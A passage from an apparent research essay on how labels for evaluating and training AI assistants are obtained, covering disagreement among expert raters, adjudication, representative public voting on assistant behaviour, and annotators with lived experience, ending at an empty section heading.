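There is less evidence that outlook explains the other factors. Jafari and colleagues say Rater C's high harm scores show that C considered the responses more dangerous, which would fit a consistently strict outlook. But in the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the responses as safer than the other two raters did, unless C misread the scale. The interviews also took place after the ratings, when people can give tidier reasons than they had at the time. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the researchers couldn't measure how often each psychiatrist would have changed their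 own rating.

Some of the disagreement the psychiatrists described came from missing information rather than conflicting values. Rater B said that judging a response meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. A psychiatrist normally knows a patient's age, history and support at home, but these raters had only one message and one reply.

#### Clinicians who did agree

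Mental health professionals can agree much more closely when the rubric leaves less to their judgment. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions of safety, using a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

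Their rubric had already settled the question that divided Raters A and C. Clinicians had to label a chatbot that never reminded the user it was an AI "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", whatever they personally thought. Labels like these are prescriptive, so they show that clinicians can apply a rule consistently but not that they would all have written the same rule.

The clinicians also all worked for the same company, had training beforehand, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier round in which 15 clinicians agreed less often. Pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings 48% of the time on whether the chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it responded with appropriate action. The rubric and training may explain much of the improvement, but the two rounds used different conversations and measures of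 agreement.

Even in the later round, some clinicians disagreed starkly, most often with one choosing "Best Practice" and another choosing "High Potential for Harm". A single serious fault was enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who differed on one item could give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in HealthBench, a much larger collection. In it, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments about whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one answer.

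Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the labels into three parts. Consistent differences in how lenient or strict the physicians were explained 2.4%, which means that a typical physician said yes about six or seven percentage points more or less often than average. The criterion explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither the physician nor the criterion explained the remaining 81.8%.

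They treat that remainder as inconsistency in how physicians judged particular cases, but it must also include real differences in whether answers met a criterion. A rough calculation separates the two. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Two physicians judging the same case differed about 22.5% of the time, so disagreement accounts for about 64% of the total variation. After subtracting the 2.4% due to leniency, about 61 of the 82 percentage points are disagreement and 21 are real differences between answers.

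#### Missing context and medical ambiguity

For 8,526 cases, Borgohain and Mariathas also had labels that a separate group of physicians had given the users' questions. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the question involved no notable uncertainty, 13.4% where the only uncertainty came from medicine itself, and 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous.

The odds of disagreement were 0.39 (0.28/0.72) with missing context or ambiguous wording, and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) without uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity made practically no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01.

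Uncertain medicine didn't divide physicians, probably because they can agree that the evidence is unsettled and therefore that a good answer should say so. Criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement of any group (19.2%), while those about asking the user for more context had the highest (30.0%). The high disagreement about asking for context complicates the finding about missing information, because questions that lack context probably have more of the criteria that physicians find hard to apply.

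Missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, adding the context and clarifying the wording could remove up to about 31% of the disagreements in these 8,526 cases, if it brought disagreement on the affected questions down to 13.2%. The reduction could be smaller because some of the difference may come from the criteria.

#### Did specialists agree more?

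Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagreed less when they graded questions in their own specialty, and found no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against matching physicians to questions by specialty, because the dataset doesn't list physicians' specialties. The researchers had a language model assign a specialty to each question, then guessed that each physician's specialty was the one they had graded most often. A cardiologist who graded mostly family medicine questions would count as a family doctor.

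Disagreement is also the wrong measure of whether matching by specialty works. If a kidney specialist spots a dangerous dose that a dermatologist misses, the specialist improves the labels but also creates a disagreement. To test matching properly, researchers would need to know physicians' actual specialties and independently check which label was right.

### Why the rater mattered more in one case than the other

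Who the rater was made a great difference in the psychiatrists' ratings but explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench. Measured by chance-corrected agreement, though, the HealthBench physicians agreed only a little better than the psychiatrists. Their agreement was about 0.36 by the rough calculation above, and the corresponding figure for the psychiatrists is Jafari and colleagues' reliability of 0.269. The 2.4% isn't directly comparable with 0.269, because it is the share of variation due to the rater's general leniency, while 0.269 is the share due to the responses.

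Differences in leniency also show up more easily on a five-point scale than in yes-or-no answers, which record no difference between two people who both find a response acceptable. A strict rater has more influence among three psychiatrists, where each supplies a third of all the ratings, than among 186 physicians, where one person hardly affects the total. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual HealthBench physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

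The raters also had different amounts of discretion. The psychiatrists had to decide how much empathy or boundary-setting was enough. HealthBench's physicians applied criteria that other physicians had agreed on, which settled some questions of value before grading began.

A small effect of physician identity doesn't show that HealthBench's physicians had the same values, because it measures only how strict or lenient each physician was overall. Raters B and C were almost equally strict overall, averaging 3.76 and 3.64, but they differed by 1.41 points on boundaries and by 0.79 in the opposite direction on severity of harm. In HealthBench, a physician who was strict about emergency referrals and lenient about tone would also look average, and the resulting disagreements would be counted as unexplained.

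#### Smaller and firmer questions

Experts tend to agree more on questions with firmer answers. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the averaged ratings of five experts had a reliability of 0.94 for Western diagnoses and 0.75 for instructions for taking a medicine. These correspond to single-rater values of about 0.76 and 0.37, both higher than for any of the psychiatrists' factors. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether answers were correct reached an average kappa of 0.61.

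Having experts judge an answer in smaller pieces can increase their agreement, but only on some criteria. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. Judging sentences raised chance-corrected agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on whether the answer communicated risks was low either way, and physicians judging single sentences have no sentence to mark when a warning is missing. For legal answers, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that experts' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they judged each point separately instead of using a five-point scale.

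Experts can disagree even on a yes-or-no question of law. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether passages in French court decisions applied a particular article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 items, for a kappa of 0.33. The researchers connect this disagreement to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the clear core of a legal concept and its uncertain borderline. Matching annotators to the task more closely wouldn't help much here, since both already had the right training.

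### Adjudication

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which another expert decides the disputed items. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) used it on 1,048 psychiatric notes from a Romanian hospital. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, what the diagnosis was. A senior psychiatrist, blinded during the review, settled their disagreements. The two agreed on the first question for 90.4% of the notes. When both thought a diagnosis was possible, they chose the same detailed diagnosis 79.9% of the time and the same broad group of disorders 89.5% of the time.

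Adjudication works well for correcting mistakes. If one pharmacist overlooked the methotrexate dose and the other didn't, a third pharmacist can check the discharge letter. It works less well when the answer is uncertain. In the French legal project, the third annotator settled 339 disputes, so one person decided a third of the final labels. If only the final labels were published, the disputed ones would look as reliable as the rest.

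Adjudicators can make their decisions more useful by recording the kind of disagreement they settled. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist separated disagreements that would change a patient's care from those that wouldn't. Developers could also have adjudicators note whether the cause was a slip, a missing fact, uncertain evidence or a difference in values, because only a slip justifies simply replacing the overruled label.

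Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have resolved their psychiatrists' disagreements. They argue that the psychiatrists had understood the instructions, that there was no correct answer to discover, and that further discussion might produce conformity rather than better judgment. This is persuasive for the AI reminder, where one psychiatrist would have had to give up a considered position, but less so for the other factors. Ninety minutes is a short time to learn eight scales, and Bentley and colleagues' results suggest that more training and more specific items can raise agreement considerably. Some of that agreement may be conformity, but some probably comes from raters interpreting the items the same way.

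### Adding context

If experts disagree because they imagine different users, developers can tell them who the user is. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this with crowdworkers in *Contextualized Evaluations*. To questions like "Is coffee good for you?", the researchers added invented details about the user, such as high blood pressure. Three crowdworkers then chose between two models' answers.

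When only the annotators saw the details, the share of judgments that matched the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on which two models they compared, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models had also seen the details before answering, the increases ranged from 3 to 9 points, and only the largest was significant. Context may help experts more, because a doctor knows what follows from high blood pressure, but this experiment doesn't test that.

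Giving annotators more details about the user can also change what the label measures. In real use, an assistant often isn't told whether the user has high blood pressure, and the best reply may be to ask. Annotators who have that detail may penalize the assistant for failing to guess it. Either the assistant should get the same details as the annotators, or the annotators should judge whether it asked for the details it needed.

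Developers can also let experts say that they can't judge an item. In Presacan and colleagues' project, psychiatrists who found a note insufficient recorded what was missing instead of guessing at a diagnosis. A developer can use those records to decide what to add, whereas a forced guess would look like an ordinary label.

### Keeping all the labels

When disagreement reflects uncertain evidence or different values, developers can keep every expert's label instead of reducing them to one. This matters most in testing. If qualified experts are evenly split between two answers and the test's answer key comes from one of them, another expert will match the key only half the time, the same as random guessing. If they are split 90 to 10, another expert will match it 82% of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that experts and random labelers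 may score alike when the right answer is highly uncertain. A model can therefore lose points on such questions without making a mistake.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends scoring models against probabilities that reflect how the experts' labels are divided. If seven of ten dermatologists call a skin lesion benign, a model that gives a 70% chance of benign should score higher than one that gives 100%. Scoring against only the majority label would favor the overconfident model.

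Measuring how divided experts are on an item requires more experts per item than most projects have. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. Two graders will disagree half the time if physicians in general are evenly divided, and 18% of the time if physicians are divided 90 to 10. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how divided physicians are.

Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. If one of three pharmacists misreads the dose and accepts daily methotrexate, that label shouldn't be treated as evidence that a third of the profession considers it acceptable. Developers should correct clear mistakes first, then preserve the disagreement that remains. If they must reduce the ratings to one number, the median limits the influence of an unusually strict or lenient rater. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* used medians, which limited the effect of one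 rater who consistently scored higher than the other three. But a median would usually have discarded Rater C's considered objection about boundaries too.

### Reporting whose outlook was used

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their clinical outlook before they start and attaching that description to their ratings. The record for a response might then show a 4 from each of two psychiatrists who accept a referral to a professional and a 2 from one who requires an explicit AI reminder, instead of an average of 3.3. A developer building a tool for a crisis hotline could give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits that setting. But a general assistant serves people in many situations, so no single outlook suits all of its users.

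Nobody has yet shown that these declarations would work. Jafari and colleagues had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, and the three also differed in specialty and experience, so the study can't separate the effects of outlook from those of the individual. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists for each declared outlook and check whether those who share one agree more with each other than with the rest. If they don't, the declared outlooks would be poor guides to how people rate.

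Even without such a test, developers can report how far their experts agreed on each question and include the rubric's instructions for known disputes, such as whether a chatbot must say it is an AI. They can also have a person review the responses that experts disagree on most. If the experts agree on the facts but disagree about what an assistant should do, their training doesn't give any one of them the authority to decide for everyone else.

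## Democratic labeling and how it differs from expert labeling

When experts agree on the facts but disagree about what an assistant should do, a developer can ask the public. In democratic labeling, a sample of a population labels the items, and its labels count because it represents that population. This requires three things. The developer has to name the population, such as adults in Brazil. The sample has to be drawn from that population at random, or by quotas that match it on traits such as age and region. And the developer has to commit to following the result, so that the annotators decide how the assistant should behave. Coyne calls this last condition authority, and most projects that aim to give the public a say don't meet it.

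### What democratic labeling is not

A large crowd can still be unrepresentative. A random sample of 1,000 people measures national opinion to within about three percentage points, while 100,000 volunteers may all share the traits that led them to volunteer. The number of labels is an even worse measure of representativeness, since a few people can produce many labels. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that an early Anthropic dataset contained 169,352 comparisons from 115 people.

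A diverse crowd includes many groups, but not in the population's proportions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings from a US pool with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters, so only about a quarter were white. Equal numbers make groups easier to compare, but they can change the result of a vote. Suppose 60% of white people and 40% of everyone else would call a reply safe. The reply would fail a majority vote in a pool that is one-quarter white, where 45% call it safe, but pass in a population that is 60% white, where 52% do.

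A poll can use the same sample as a democratic vote, but its only purpose is to find out what people think. A developer with a perfect forecast of public opinion could therefore skip the poll, but people would still hold an election even if a forecaster could name the winner.

Language models' forecasts of people's answers are far from perfect. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered survey questions in the roles of 640 invented people. The share choosing a given answer was off by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. In *PLURAL* (2026), a language model turned real people's answers to a values survey in 20 countries into invented requests with preferred replies, but the people surveyed never judged an AI's reply.

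### Comparison with expert labeling

| | Expert labeling | Democratic labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who are in a position to know the answer | A sample that matches the population |
| Weighting | More weight for annotators with better records | Equal weight, except to correct the sample's proportions |
| Disagreement | Someone may be wrong, or the case may be unclear | People want different things |
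| Mistakes | A label that doesn't fit the facts | Misreading the question, or voting on a false belief |

Weighting by reliability would give some citizens several votes. Polling weights instead restore each group's share of the population, without judging anyone's competence. If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double.

Quality checks also need more care in democratic labeling. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. That is reasonable in research, but in a vote the second check would disenfranchise people for holding an unusual view, such as sincerely thinking that none of the conversations is unsafe. A question that checks whether people read the conversation would be fairer.

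### Projects from 2022 to 2024

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, wanted to stop majority votes from hiding minority views about which online comments are toxic. Their software learns from past labels how each annotator tends to judge. In their main test, online moderators chose the mix of gender, race and political affiliation for a 12-seat jury. The software draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 draws and takes the median of the averages.

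Sixteen moderators chose juries that had, on average, 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white members. These juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve divisive comments, with pairs of annotators disagreeing 46.4% of the time about the comments whose decisions were reversed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible, but a single practitioner chooses them, and they never see the comment or talk to each other, so the result is closer to a forecast than to a vote. The quality of the forecast also varies across datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared jury learning with newer methods on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but did much worse on the largest dataset,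 which also concerned toxicity.

DICES (2023) used real ratings of 350 conversations. Every rater judged every conversation, which left 104 ratings of each after some raters were removed. In-house safety experts labeled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%.

This could mean that ordinary people miss dangers. But these experts also write the guidelines for safety raters, so their labels partly reflect company policy. The questions also covered political bias and product endorsements, not just physical harm. And a majority vote can pass a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe. If one-third of raters were enough to fail a conversation, more conversations would have failed.

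Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, came closer to a representative sample. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including groups in the UK and the US matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Each group had 300 people, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data. Participants chose their own topics to discuss with chatbots and rated the opening replies of up to four models. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared with three others.

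PRISM shows how much people's preferences differ, but it was not a vote. Participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt usually had only one judge. Also, no company had promised to act on the ratings.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people voted on principles instead of replies. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography but not race, and excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275, and participants cast 38,252 votes in all.

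The researchers chose which statements to keep by group-aware consensus rather than overall support. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. If two-thirds of participants are in the first group, a statement that 95% of that group and 55% of the second support has 82% support overall but scores only 0.52 (0.95 × 0.55). A statement that 80% of each group supports has slightly less overall support but scores 0.64. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in each group.

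Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two sets of principles shared about half of their ideas. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and performed about as well as the other model in mathematics and language. This is good evidence that public input can shape a working model without making it less capable. The researchers still chose which statements to remove and how many to keep, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

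### Projects from 2025 and 2026

A representative sample can still give a misleading result if the options are too similar. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular response to grief. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the default English replies of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

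When a model wrote four replies to the same request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, so people who wanted such a reply usually couldn't choose one. Telling the model to write four replies representing diverse values raised that share to 60%. The researchers then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators. They balanced part of this dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but deliberately avoided calling that part representative.

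For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four replies to value-laden prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec and found about 80% agreement. It then adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. This is consultation, since OpenAI kept the final say. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the changes reflected what they had meant.

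*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) is a much larger study, in which 23,404 people in the UK and the US, recruited across 22 demographic groups, judged 28 models. It measures which models different groups prefer, but again nobody had agreed to act on the results. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) starts with an existing pool of raters and either selects a panel that fits population quotas or reweights the raters to match them. The paper cautions that such quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Crowdworkers who fit the quotas may also differ from people of the same age and gender who would never sign up for such work.

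### The case for letting the public decide

The argument for giving value-laden items to the public has five premises:

1. Some questions about an assistant's behavior remain open even when everyone knows the relevant facts.
2. The developer has to choose a default anyway, and that choice affects many people who disagree with it.
3. Anyone who makes such a choice for others needs a justification that they could reasonably accept.
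4. Knowing more than they do is not enough.
5. Giving everyone an equal chance to take part in the decision is enough.

If all five are true, a representative sample should settle these questions.

The fourth premise comes from the philosopher David Estlund. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that people should be in charge because they know better. A dietitian may know what someone should eat, but that doesn't entitle the dietitian to decide what they eat. Estlund adds that an educated elite might share biases that cancel out the benefits of its education. A panel of doctors, for example, would know more about medicine than the public but would also be richer.

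Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. If only fairness mattered, we could settle disputes by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally. Part of the case for voting is that we expect it to do better than chance. So even on this view, a public that knows nothing about a question is a poor judge of it.

The second and fifth premises are easier to dispute. The second is disputable because people who dislike an assistant's answers can often switch to another, which they can't do with a law. It is more convincing when a few companies dominate the market, or when a school or employer chooses the assistant. As for the fifth, an equal chance of selection would require a real lottery, but most projects recruit from online panels, so people who haven't joined one have no chance of being selected.

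### Objections and replies

#### Uninformed majorities

Voters may choose badly because they have the facts wrong. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who is judging replies to a user in a health crisis, in *Chain of Alignment*. She prefers whichever reply she thinks will keep the user alive, but she has no medical training, so she may guess wrong and give a label that misrepresents what she wants.

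One approach is to let the public choose the goals and experts choose the means. A study tested this on mental health questions with about 600 people representative of the US public and seven mental health experts. One group of about 300 discussed what an AI assistant should achieve, the experts refined the resulting goals, and a second group of about 300 voted on them. The final sets of goals had 96% to 98% support. The experts then wrote rules for meeting these goals, and a language model used the rules to score 65 replies. Its scores correlated closely with the experts' judgments (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

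Such goals may get near-unanimous support partly because they are so general. Almost everyone wants an assistant to keep people safe and respect their choices, but people disagree about what it should do when those goals conflict. If experts settle that conflict while writing the rules, they make a value judgment that the public was supposed to make.

Another reply is to have participants deliberate before voting, as citizens' assemblies do, by hearing from experts, questioning them, and discussing the issue. OpenAI's participants judged each behavior in isolation, so they could, for example, approve erotic content without considering children's safety. Experts could raise such considerations and correct factual errors without getting a vote. Whoever picks the experts can steer the outcome, so people on opposing sides should each choose some of them.

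#### Majorities and minority groups

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that *Collective Constitutional AI* is a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose govern everyone. An experiment with the PRISM data shows how this can hurt a minority. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people, let them choose their favorite model, and measured how well it suited the whole US sample. Panels of 100 white people tended to choose models with higher average ratings than representative panels did, so a developer who looked only at the average would prefer the all-white panels. But the models those panels chose suited non-white people less well.

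Group-aware consensus offers some protection, but only to groups that the software finds in the voting patterns. The members of a 2% religious minority, spread across both opinion groups, could all vote no and barely affect the score. Konya and colleagues went further by requiring more than two-thirds support in every group they tracked, including groups defined by religion, ethnicity and political party. That comes close to giving every group a veto, which makes it hard to change the assistant's default behavior.

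Developers could also give more weight to the votes of people with more at stake. Suppose 30 people in a sample of 1,000 belong to the group that a reply concerns, and 24 of them object to it. If 60% of the other 970 approve, the reply still passes easily. To reverse that result, developers would have to count each vote from the affected group about 11 times as much as anyone else's. Few people would accept a weight that large unless the difference in stakes were very clear.

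Who has the most at stake can itself be the question in dispute. On abortion, some people would give extra weight to women who could become pregnant. Others believe that the fetus has the most at stake, and would want someone to vote on its behalf. Stake weighting works better for something like a slur, where it is clear whom the word targets. (That group may also know better than outsiders what the word means, but that is a reason to consult its members as witnesses, not to give them extra votes.)

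#### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

Johannes Himmelreich (2023), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create new injustices, has moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make existing government agencies and officials more democratic.

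The objection about resources is weaker against sampling than against mass participation. PRISM's 1,500 participants spent an average of 70 minutes each and earned £9 an hour, so paying them cost about £15,750 before fees. Deliberation would cost more, but a company could still afford it for a few important questions.

The first two objections are more serious. An assistant can't fine or imprison anyone, so it may not need the kind of authorization a government does. And where there is a law, a company's survey shouldn't override it. But legislatures are unlikely to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and many people wouldn't want them to. If the public doesn't decide, somebody at the company will. For a few contested defaults, a public vote seems better, provided the company publishes the question, the sample and the result, and says in advance how it will use the result. Otherwise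 the vote may mainly help the company avoid blame, a risk that Gordon and colleagues acknowledge for jury learning.

### Three test cases

#### The dose in item A

The correct methotrexate dose is a fact, so a public vote can't settle it. Deliberation would help only because a pharmacist would tell everyone the answer, and the developer could ask the pharmacist directly. The public could reasonably decide, for example, whether summaries should be short or include every warning, once experts had explained what a short one might leave out.

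#### The abortion question in item D

A panel of obstetricians, lawyers and ethicists could correct false statements about medicine or law in either answer, but it would have no special right to decide whether an assistant should take a side.

A public vote has more legitimacy than expert labeling, but the wording of the question matters. If people are asked which answer about abortion they prefer, some will pick the one that agrees with them. In a country where 60% hold one view, the assistant could then promote that view even if most people would rather it stayed neutral. Voters should instead be asked whether the assistant should take a side at all, before they know which side it would take.

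Existing projects suggest that people respond differently to principles and to replies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants supported principles about balance and objectivity, and the resulting model seems to have declined political questions more often. But PRISM's participants gave lower ratings to replies with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower ratings to refusals. People may support neutrality as a principle but find neutral replies irritating. Or they may dislike evasive replies but like neutral ones that set out the main positions, as the neutral answer in item D does. Developers could find out which is true by showing people both kinds of reply.

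Democratic labeling also depends on which population votes. A sample of Americans has no obvious right to decide how an assistant discusses abortion in Poland or Brazil. Separate votes in each country would avoid that problem, but they could leave the minority in a country with an assistant that always sides against them.

#### How firmly to press vaccination

Suppose a parent tells an assistant that they don't want their child to have the measles vaccine. Specialists should decide what the assistant says about the vaccine's safety and the dangers of measles. Whether repeated urging persuades parents or puts them off is also a factual question, but one for people who study persuasion, not pediatricians. How far the assistant should push a parent who has said no, given that other children may catch the disease, is a question of values.

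A developer could brief a representative sample on the evidence and offer three options. The assistant could recommend the vaccine once, recommend it and respond to the parent's objections, or keep returning to the subject in later conversations. Suppose 30% choose the first option, 45% the second and 25% the third. No option has a majority, but if people prefer options closer to their own favorite, the middle one would beat the first by 70% to 30% and the third by 75% to 25% in a head-to-head vote, so it is a reasonable choice.

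Weighting by stake would not simplify this vote, because two groups with a strong claim to extra weight might disagree. Parents of children who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons depend on other families to vaccinate, and might want the assistant to be persistent. Parents whose children have had a serious reaction to a vaccine might want it to stop after one mention.

The result should also depend on the evidence that voters heard. If later research showed that repeated urging makes parents less likely to vaccinate, many people who chose the third option would probably change their minds, and the developer should ask again.

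## Lived experience as a form of expertise

A parent whose child had a serious reaction to a vaccine knows things most voters don't, such as which reassuring phrases make a frightened parent stop listening. This knowledge comes from lived experience, which means having been in or close to the situation an item concerns.

*A philosophical exploration of experience-based expertise in mental health care* reports that health institutions increasingly employ former patients as "experts by experience", although the idea behind the role is still unclear. AI developers need a clearer idea of the role because they have to decide which outputs to send to people with lived experience and what to ask them.

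### What people learn from being in a situation

Item C is advice to someone with type 1 diabetes who wants to fast during Ramadan. An annotator who has the same condition and has kept the fast for several years may know things relevant to the advice that most people don't.

Part of what people learn from lived experience is vocabulary. A user with diabetes who writes "I keep going low in the afternoon" means that their blood sugar is falling, which can be dangerous. An annotator who doesn't know the expression might approve a sympathetic reply about mood. People also learn what a familiar phrase can imply. A doctor may say "your religion excuses you from fasting" as reassurance, but someone who has heard it at every appointment may take it to mean that the doctor won't help them fast.

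The annotator also knows from experience how hard the advice can be to follow. Treating low blood sugar means eating or drinking, which ends that day's fast, and when the drop comes an hour before sunset, it is tempting to wait. Advice to "eat something if you feel unwell" may therefore fail when the person most needs to eat. An exact blood sugar reading at which to stop fasting makes waiting harder to justify.

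Finally, the annotator knows which advice people can use. Some people avoid finger-prick tests while fasting because they believe that drawing blood breaks the fast. Medical guidance for Ramadan says that it doesn't, but a person who believes it does may not test at all if an answer recommends four tests a day without mentioning this guidance.

### What lived experience is not

Recruiting annotators by demographic category is only a rough shortcut, because belonging to the same group as the user doesn't guarantee relevant experience. Most Muslims have never fasted with type 1 diabetes, and neither has someone diagnosed last month. But a mother who has got up before dawn to check a fasting teenager's blood sugar has relevant experience even though she doesn't have the disease.

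Lived experience also differs from opinion, such as "I don't like this answer," because it can support testable claims. For example, a developer could check the claim "People who are fasting will skip the blood test unless the answer says it's allowed" by asking other people who fast.

Expertise from lived experience is also different from a right to be represented. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, distinguish political from technical contributions to public decisions. People contribute politically because they have a stake in the outcome, so a survey or a spokesperson can represent them. They contribute technically because of what they know, so any substitute must know at least as much. Someone diagnosed last month has as good a claim as anyone to a say in how assistants treat diabetics, but can't yet report what a month of fasting with diabetes is like.

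### The argument

The case for hiring people with lived experience as annotators has four premises:

1. Some facts about an output's quality concern how people in a particular situation will read it, or what will happen when they try to use it.
2. Being in that situation gives people access to those facts.
3. Outsiders can't get the same access cheaply.
4. Developers should get labels from people with access to the relevant facts, if the price is reasonable.

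People with the experience should therefore label such items, or at least the parts that depend on these facts. In Coyne's terms, their labels are evidence. The argument applies equally to night-shift workers judging advice about sleep, because it doesn't depend on fairness or oppression.

An objection to the first premise is that experience is subjective and so can't be evidence of a fact. Larkin, Bortolotti and Lim reply in *Expertise as perspectives in dialogue* that it depends on what the experience is meant to be evidence of. One person's account of depression shows that depression can feel that way, but not what caused it or how the next person will feel. How a sentence comes across to someone is likewise a fact, even though it's a fact about their mind.

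In their own project, five young people who had used mental health services and six people with academic or clinical backgrounds worked together to identify what good emergency mental health staff do, using films of staff talking to young people in crisis. Philosophers and psychologists usually connect a person's control over their life with responsibility. Partly because of what the young people said, the project instead recommended telling patients that they can contribute to positive change. "Responsibility" can suggest blame, which is hard to hear in a crisis. The example shows the kind of implied meaning that specialists can miss, though it is the researchers' own account and they don't report testing the two wordings on other patients.

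### Sheep farmers and scientists

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case that supports the second premise. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated hill pastures in Cumbria, in northwest England. Local farmers knew a lot about their sheep and how rainwater behaved on the hills, but the scientists dealing with the contamination were reluctant to take their advice.

Collins and Evans (2002) argue in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the farmers were experts in the full sense, and in some respects knew more than the government's scientists. They call such people "experience-based experts" and reject the more common phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anybody can be an expert, whereas these experts belong to small specialist groups.

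Collins and Evans also argue that experience alone does not make someone an expert. Someone can spend years lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it, because anyone could do it just as well without practice. This suggests that an annotator's experience adds nothing on items that a careful newcomer would label the same way.

Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can hold an informed conversation about it but can't necessarily do the work. The farmers had contributory expertise. Combining it with the scientists' knowledge required only one side to learn to understand the other, and Collins and Evans think the scientists should have done so. A developer is in the scientists' position. An annotator with diabetes doesn't need to understand reward models,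 but the developer has to ask questions that draw out what the annotator knows.

A badly framed question can make relevant knowledge look irrelevant. Collins and colleagues explain that the scientists asked how radioactive substances decay and interact with soil and plants, which left the farmers with little to add. The farmers' knowledge would have been central if the scientists had asked about raising sheep on radioactive pasture. Rubrics can have the same flaw. If the rubric for item C asks only whether the insulin advice is correct, an experienced annotator has little to contribute. That annotator could say much more if asked, "Could you follow this advice on a working day?"

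### Standpoint theory and epistemic injustice

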